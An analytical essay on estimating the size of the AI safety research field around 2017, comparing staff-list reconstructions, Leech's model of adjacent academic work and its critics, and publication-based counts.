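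The straight-line totals of 34 and 39 are more believable, and they are close to the 30 to 36 that the corrected spending survey implied. Some of that agreement is luck, because the reconstructions have too many people at DeepMind and FHI and too few at universities, and these errors partly cancel. The straight lines give the five main groups 5 to 16 more researchers than the evidence supports, and leave only 2.5 to 5 for the rest of the world. Most of the 20 small academic projects in Farquhar's survey, which had money for 7 to 10 FTE in 2017, have no row in either list. Someone who starts from the organisations of 2022 or 2025 will tend to miss small projects that ended when their grants did.

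### The argument over the upward revisions

Filan disputed the 2015 figure, recalling at most 30 people that year. The table's rows add up to 56, though McAleese gave the figure as about 50. McAleese blamed the excess on the rule that held each organisation's staff constant, citing DeepMind as an example, and suggested that a better model might start each organisation with one researcher and let it grow steadily. This would still be wrong for groups that grew fast and then levelled off.

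The suggested model gives about 25 for 2015 and the original straight line gives about 22, both within Filan's limit. Under the constant rule, the field also nearly doubles in one year, from 56 in 2015 to 108 in 2016, because the rule counts five rows with a founding date of 2016 at full size from that year. Three of the five are the groups led by Krueger, Steinhardt and Evans.

Another commenter noticed that McAleese's figure for 2016 had gone from under 50 to over 100, and that the revisions to past years were consistently upward. The commenter suggested that McAleese keeps discovering people who had already been working on AI safety for years. If so, the latest count must also be missing people, and the commenter roughly estimated that the true number might be 50% to 100% higher.

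McAleese replied that the new list had more organisations and that the rule had changed. For 2017, the worked example supports the change of rule as the explanation. Only the four new rows suggest that some organisations were discovered late, and they add 11 people under the constant rule and about 2 under the straight-line rule. Both figures overstate the effect of late discovery, because Truthful AI did not exist in 2017 and McAleese already knew about GoodAI in 2022, when it appeared in the main table but not in the growth table.

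The commenter may still be right about later years. The 2025 list includes eight groups with founding dates from 2018 to 2021 that the 2022 tables don't name. Together they have 69 staff, including 20 at the Stanford Center for AI Safety. McAleese may have counted a few of these people under "Other", and some of the groups were surely smaller in 2022, but the earlier count still seems to have missed a fair number of people. So late discovery could be a good reason to think the 2025 total is too low, even if it isn't why the 2017 figure rose.

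A commenter from CHAI raised a different objection, that the analysis counts people at AI safety organisations rather than people working on AI safety. Some staff at these organisations do other things, but the commenter expected the people working on AI safety elsewhere, especially in universities, to outnumber them. The commenter also thought that CHAI had about 18 technical FTE in 2025, compared with McAleese's figure of 10. McAleese accepted the main point, described the staff count as a proxy for the size of the field, and considered adding a category for researchers who split their time between safety and other work.

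The worked example can't settle this objection, because both lists consist mostly of organisations and named research groups, and a growth rule can't recover people who were never listed. In a 2024 thread, *what happened to the only 400 people work in ai safety*, McAleese suspected that university safety research had grown faster than the new organisations associated with effective altruism. If so, the lists miss a larger share of the field today than they would have missed in 2017.

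The choice of rule also changes how fast the field seems to have grown. The 2025 analysis reports growth of 21% a year in technical staff, and a commenter noted that this was slower than the growth of capabilities research, which they put at 30% to 40%. But the constant rule makes growth look slower by inflating the early counts. Growth from 110 researchers in 2017 to the 604 whom McAleese counted as active in 2025 is about 24% a year, while growth from 34 to 604 is about 43% a year, faster than the commenter's estimate for capabilities research.

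## Researchers in adjacent fields who were left out

The CHAI commenter who objected to McAleese's 2025 count expected more people to be working on AI safety outside the listed organisations than inside them. Leech made a similar complaint in 2020 about the usual figures, including Farquhar's spending total and 80,000 Hours' limit of 100 people. Four groups are often left out: academics with small safety grants, machine-learning researchers on neighbouring topics, strategy researchers, and students and hobbyists. The main counts differ widely in how they treat these groups.

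| Count | Holders of the 2015 grants | Machine-learning researchers on adjacent topics | Strategy researchers | Students and hobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar's spending survey | In, in proportion to spending | Out, unless a safety grant paid them | In, on a separate line | Paid students in, hobbyists out |
| Organisations' research staff | Out, unless also on the staff | Out | Out | CHAI's students in, interns and hobbyists out |
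| SoerenMind's list | Probably in, as part-timers | Probably out | Unclear | Some students in, hobbyists probably out |
| AI Watch | In, if their safety work was visible | Mostly out | In | In, if they had published something original |
| McAleese's lists, for 2017 | Out, unless at a listed group | Out | In, in a separate total | Out, unless at a listed group |
| Leech's model of academia | Probably in | In, at a fifth of full weight | Out | Unclear |

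SoerenMind never posted the names, so that row is partly guesswork.

### Academics with Future of Life Institute grants

Nearly 300 teams applied for the Future of Life Institute's 37 AI safety grants in 2015, according to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Holding one of these grants is weak evidence that someone did alignment research, because only three of the first ten projects in the institute's alphabetical list dealt directly with getting AI systems to do what people want. Paul Christiano proposed systems that act as a human overseer would, Owain Evans wanted to infer people's preferences from their often irrational choices, and Benja Fallenstein worked on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human interests.

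Another four projects were technical but mostly further from alignment. Alex Aiken planned software that comes with proofs of its correctness, and Stefano Ermon wanted guarantees for the probabilistic reasoning in machines such as self-driving cars. Thomas Dietterich studied systems that detect when they face something their designers didn't anticipate. Vincent Conitzer's project on machines that make moral judgements arguably belongs with the earlier group of three. The remaining projects covered legal liability, possible routes to superintelligence, and how to divide effort between near-term and long-term problems.

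Other counts would already include the three alignment researchers, because Fallenstein was at MIRI, Evans was at FHI, and Christiano had joined OpenAI by the end of 2016. Adding every grantee to the organisations' staff lists would therefore count these three twice, and most of the people this added would be working on something else.

The institute recommended $1.5 million for a strategy centre under Nick Bostrom and about $449,000 for four conference and education projects. Dividing the whole $7 million by the cost of a researcher would count these grants as if they paid for technical staff.

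Leaving the grantees out altogether was a mistake. The 20 small technical projects in Farquhar's survey had enough money for 7 to 10 FTE in 2017, which is a lot in a field of perhaps 30 to 50. Counting everyone on those projects as full-time would be at least as misleading in the other direction. Farquhar's method of counting only the money spent on safety handles them best. On a strict reading of "full-time", only students or postdocs who spent their whole working year on such a project would qualify, and the grant records don't show how many did.

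### Machine-learning researchers on neighbouring topics

This group is by far the largest. In *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched three academic databases for 11 topics, from robustness and fairness to AI policy. They adjusted each query until about 90% of sampled results were on topic. Interpretability, which tries to explain why a system produced a given output, drove most of the growth up to 2019. There was still little work on interruptibility and reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way nobody intended. Those two topics are much closer to what FHI and DeepMind's safety team were doing.

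The articles Juric and colleagues found included work far from alignment. The most common keywords included "fuzzy systems" (929 times) and "genetic algorithms" (738 times), and the journal with the most technical articles was *Expert Systems with Applications*. For verification, which means proving that a system meets its specification, they couldn't find a query that returned mostly relevant work.

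Whether these people helped with alignment is a separate question from whether they meant to. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, gave ten research areas "entirely subjective" scores for how much they help to reduce existential risk from AI. Critch also scored how far technical progress in each area lagged behind what was needed. Five of the ten bear on this question:

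| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1/10 | 5/10 | 3/10 |
| Preference learning | 1/10 | 5/10 | 1/10 |
| Agent foundations | 3/10 | 9/10 | 8/10 |
| Fairness | 6/10 | 7/10 | 3/10 |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 8/10 | 6/10 |

Counting researchers by Critch's scores would produce an odd list. Preference learning, where CHAI and the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind did much of their work, would be among the first areas excluded. Agent foundations, MIRI's speciality, would rank below fairness. Critch scored robustness lower because companies need it to sell products, so progress on it mostly speeds up AI deployment.

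Critch scored areas by how much they help with survival, which he distinguished from alignment. Someone who cares only about alignment would score them differently. But a rule based on usefulness would require judging each area, and experts disagree about areas at the core of the field as well as at its edge.

People also disagree about the value of work within a single area. In the comments on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a researcher who was deploying AI models in hospital radiology clinics estimated that over 90% of explainability work had very little value for understanding how AI models work. Another commenter doubted that verification was useful yet. Proving that a program meets its specification requires a formal specification, and nobody has one for "recognises kittens", let alone for "doesn't manipulate us".

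A declared purpose is easier to check, though it can depend on what a group calls its work. Leech gave the Stanford Center for AI Safety as an example of work outside the recognised field, noting that it covered many relevant topics without mentioning artificial general intelligence or alignment. McAleese's 2025 list includes the same centre, with 20 researchers. Its staff could be counted as adjacent or as part of the field for the same work.

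### Strategists, students and hobbyists

Strategy researchers belong in a count of everyone working to reduce AI risk, but not in a count of alignment researchers. Including them makes a large difference, because the strategy budget in the spending survey would have paid for 14 to 21 FTE in 2017, at least half as many as the technical budgets. Comparing a total that includes them, as Wiblin's limit of 100 probably does, with one that doesn't, such as Todd's 30, is therefore misleading.

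Publications are a poor way to find these researchers. Juric and colleagues found no significant volume of AI policy papers before 2018, yet FHI alone had nine people working mainly on AI strategy in the autumn of 2017.

Students are harder to classify than strategists. A doctoral student at CHAI who spent most of the week on alignment was doing as much research as many paid staff, and should be counted in proportion to that time. Most hobbyists don't belong in the count, though Leech noted that the field had a lot of them. If each of the 400 members of 80,000 Hours' discussion group had spent two hours a week on research, they would have added 20 FTE (400 × 2 ÷ 40). That would be a large addition, but many of them were probably reading rather than doing research, and two hours a week is only 0.05 FTE, half the level at which statisticians following the OECD's manual should start checking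 people individually.

### Leech's estimate of the academic contribution

Leech accepted that explicit safety work was tiny, but argued that academics in adjacent areas contributed at least as much, to within an order of magnitude. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* first argues that some capabilities research also makes present-day systems safer. For example, a system that fails whenever its input is noisy is both less capable and less safe. It then argues that some work on making present-day systems safe will carry over to the much more advanced systems that alignment researchers worry about.

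Leech turned this into a formula for the share of academic AI research that is relevant to long-term safety:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- SR is the safety-relevant share of all academic AI work.
- C is the share of AI work that goes on capabilities.
- S is the share that goes on short-term safety, meaning the safety of present-day systems.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety.
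- SL is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety.

The first term covers capabilities researchers whose work happens to help, and the second covers people who work on short-term safety directly. Multiplying SR by the number of academics in AI gives the number of relevant academics. Leech's rough estimate for the whole field around 2020 was 84,000 to 103,000 computer scientists, excluding industry, other academic subjects, and well-known university safety groups such as FHI and CHAI. Leech then assumed that adjacent work was 80% less effective than explicit work, so each relevant academic counts as a fifth of a safety researcher.

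Here is the calculation with invented inputs. Suppose 80% of AI work is on capabilities and 5% on short-term safety, and suppose both overlaps are 10%. Then

SR = (0.80 × 0.10 × 0.10) + (0.05 × 0.10) = 0.008 + 0.005 = 1.3%

That makes 1,092 to 1,339 relevant academics, who count as 218 to 268 safety researchers after the discount. Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

| Invented inputs | SR | Relevant academics | After the discount |
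|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.3% | 1,092–1,339 | 218–268 |
| CS is 30% | 2.9% | 2,436–2,987 | 487–597 |
| CS is zero | 0.5% | 420–515 | 84–103 |
| SL is 1% | 0.13% | 109–134 | 22–27 |
| Discount is 98% | 1.3% | 1,092–1,339 | 22–27 |

The size of the field has little effect on the estimate, since the high figure is only 23% above the low one. SL matters most because it multiplies both terms. Leech acknowledged that if short-term safety work has nothing to do with long-term safety, the academic contribution is zero however many academics there are. The discount matters just as much as SL, since cutting an academic's weight from 20% to 2% changes the estimate by the same factor as cutting SL from 10% to 1%.

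With these inputs, more than three-fifths of the relevant academics are capabilities researchers rather than safety researchers. The formula also uses the same SL for both groups. Capabilities work that improves safety by accident could easily carry over less well than work designed to make systems safe, in which case the first term should be smaller.

Leech's conclusion would hold even with little overlap, though. At the 80% discount, 250 relevant academics, or between 0.24% and 0.30% of the field, count as much as 50 full-time safety researchers. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to believe that well under 1% of academic AI research helps with alignment, or that the discount should be much larger than 80%. Most of the people who replied to Leech took the second view.

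None of these results is a headcount for 2017, because the field was smaller then, academics also teach, and the discounted figures measure usefulness rather than the number of people.

### The replies and Leech's answers

Buck Shlegeris, by then an established alignment researcher, gave roughly a 30% chance that Leech was about right. Shlegeris thought that alignment probably needs focused attention and that people trying to do something else would rarely help with its core problems. Shlegeris estimated that explicit safety research accounted for about 70% of the work, weighted by value.

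We can work out Shlegeris's implied discount from the 70%. Suppose there were 100 full-time safety researchers in 2020 and between 1,092 and 1,339 relevant academics, as in the example. If the safety researchers produced 70% of the value, the academics produced the other 30%, as much as 43 safety researchers would have. Each academic then counts for 3% to 4% of a safety researcher, a discount of 96% to 97%. But 43 is within an order of magnitude of 100, so Shlegeris's estimate contradicts Leech's claim less than it first seems to.

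Leech agreed that weighting by value would be better, but had used headcounts because they were easier to get. Leech also replied that breaking the problem into parts might show where indirect work helps least, but was already nervous about how many adjustable inputs the model had.

Shlegeris also criticised Leech's examples. Leech had listed nine useful ideas from academia over about two decades, including inverse reinforcement learning, a way to infer someone's goals from their behaviour. In the same post, Leech judged two ideas that safety researchers had published in 2019 alone to be more significant than any of the nine. Shlegeris thought this fitted badly with the claim that the two groups contributed similar amounts. Leech replied that the nine were only the ones that had come to mind, and that a proper search would find more. That is fair, but there is still little direct evidence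 that the contributions were similar.

A commenter who signed as Vojta asked how much value work loses for alignment when its author doesn't have alignment in mind, and would not have been surprised by any loss between 10% and 98%. In the worked example, academic work would equal that of about 1,000 safety researchers with a 10% loss and about 25 with a 98% loss. Vojta concluded that persuading academics to care about the problem could be very valuable.

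The most important reply on neglectedness came from Benjamin Todd, who argued that nearly every problem has a large academic field next to it, so counting adjacent researchers only for AI safety would make comparisons with other problems unfair. Another commenter noted that people still call animal welfare neglected even though thousands of biologists study animals. Todd quoted 80,000 Hours' method, which counts only direct effort when scoring neglectedness and allows for indirect effort when judging how solvable a problem is. For example, little money goes directly to preventing ageing, but general biomedical research probably produces most of the progress, so a big increase in direct effort would speed up progress less than the small starting budget suggests.

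Todd conceded that the effect should be larger for problems that look very small, so AI safety might fall somewhat relative to problems such as climate change. Leech accepted that adjusting every problem equally would not change their ranking, but thought the absolute level still mattered because people planning their work need to know whether thousands of capable newcomers are about to arrive.

In the earlier example of diminishing returns, 50 explicit researchers plus the equivalent of about 250 from academia would make an effective field of 300. Someone using the headcount to estimate their impact as one more researcher would then expect to remove about 0.005% of the risk instead of 0.029%. Leech nevertheless doubted that this should change how highly people rank AI safety, because even the larger field was extremely small compared with the investment in capabilities.

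A total can also hide a shortage in one field. One commenter noted that if a safe system needs both robustness and alignment, plenty of work on robustness doesn't make up for a lack of work on alignment. After reading the replies, Leech concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound."

### What publication counts add

Counting published articles is one way to measure adjacent work without guessing at overlaps, but two counts for 2017 differ by a factor of about 100.

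The larger count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 safety-related articles from 2017 to 2022 and growth of 315%, so the 2022 output was 4.15 times that of 2017. If output rose by the same number of articles every year, the six-year total is 15.45 times the 2017 output, which puts 2017 at about 1,900 articles. If it rose by the same percentage every year, 2017 comes to about 2,200. A later update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, gives 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023 and growth of 312%. The same method implies 2,900 to 3,300 articles for 2018, which is consistent with the 2017 estimates after a year of growth.

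ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* counts as AI safety research any work aimed at making AI systems function as intended in real-world use with few harmful side effects. This includes robustness, explainability, bias, testing and verification as well as alignment, but excludes most work on privacy and public policy. Staff labelled sample articles by hand, and ETO used the labels to build a classifier and ran it on every English-language AI article in its collection. ETO calls the definition very broad and warns of false positives.

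The definition is broad, but it excludes research agendas such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and is less likely to cover papers that mainly reframe a problem. ETO's company rankings show how different its subject is from the one Farquhar surveyed. ETO's *AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2024, lists the engineering firm Robert Bosch, but not OpenAI, among the ten companies with the most articles.

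The smaller count comes from *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022), which found that the number of articles per year rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 by 2022. The researchers counted Alignment Forum posts and preprints, which are papers posted online before formal review. They gathered the preprints from existing bibliographies, a newsletter and their own reading, then removed any that weren't about alignment.

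Kirchner and colleagues' 2017 figure is almost certainly too low, because the Alignment Forum, which supplied three-quarters of the articles in this part of their analysis, opened only in 2018. When they noticed that the number of preprints in their collection fell sharply after 2019, they suspected they had missed some and trained a classifier to find more. It added 4,621 preprints to the original 707. Some of these were surely adjacent work, since the classifier sorted papers by their titles and abstracts, not by why they were written.

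*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020), one of the bibliographies they used, gives another reason for doubt. It collects about 360 papers, reports and books that organisations with a safety focus produced from 2016 to 2020, an average of 72 a year. The total includes strategy research and work that never appeared as a preprint, and output was probably below average in 2017, but these differences don't easily explain a drop from 72 to under 20. The database was also strict, leaving out any paper that its authors would probably have written without worrying about transformative AI, because far too many papers are "merely relevant to safety."

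The gap between 20 and 2,000 articles comes mostly from the definition and partly from missing data. A more recent count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, found 2,328 safety papers at machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2026, roughly as many as would meet ETO's definition across all academic outlets in 2017 alone.

Turning any of these figures into people takes two more numbers:

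researchers = articles × authors per article ÷ articles per researcher

Twenty articles would represent 5 people if each article had one author and each researcher wrote four, or 60 people if each article had three authors and each researcher wrote only one. Under the same assumptions, 2,000 articles would represent between 500 and 6,000 people. Both ranges include everyone who spent a month on one paper.

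Averages don't help much because output was so uneven. In Kirchner and colleagues' data, most researchers had fewer than five articles, while Stuart Armstrong of FHI had at least 239 out of roughly 3,200. Some preprints had more than 60 authors, while forum posts usually had one. Results that MIRI withheld would not appear in publication data.

Riedel and Deibel date a preprint by its first appearance, then change the date once a journal publishes it, so their count of articles for 2017 can shrink years later. "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper that Nate Soares of MIRI wrote with Levinstein, was available by 2017 but counts towards 2020.
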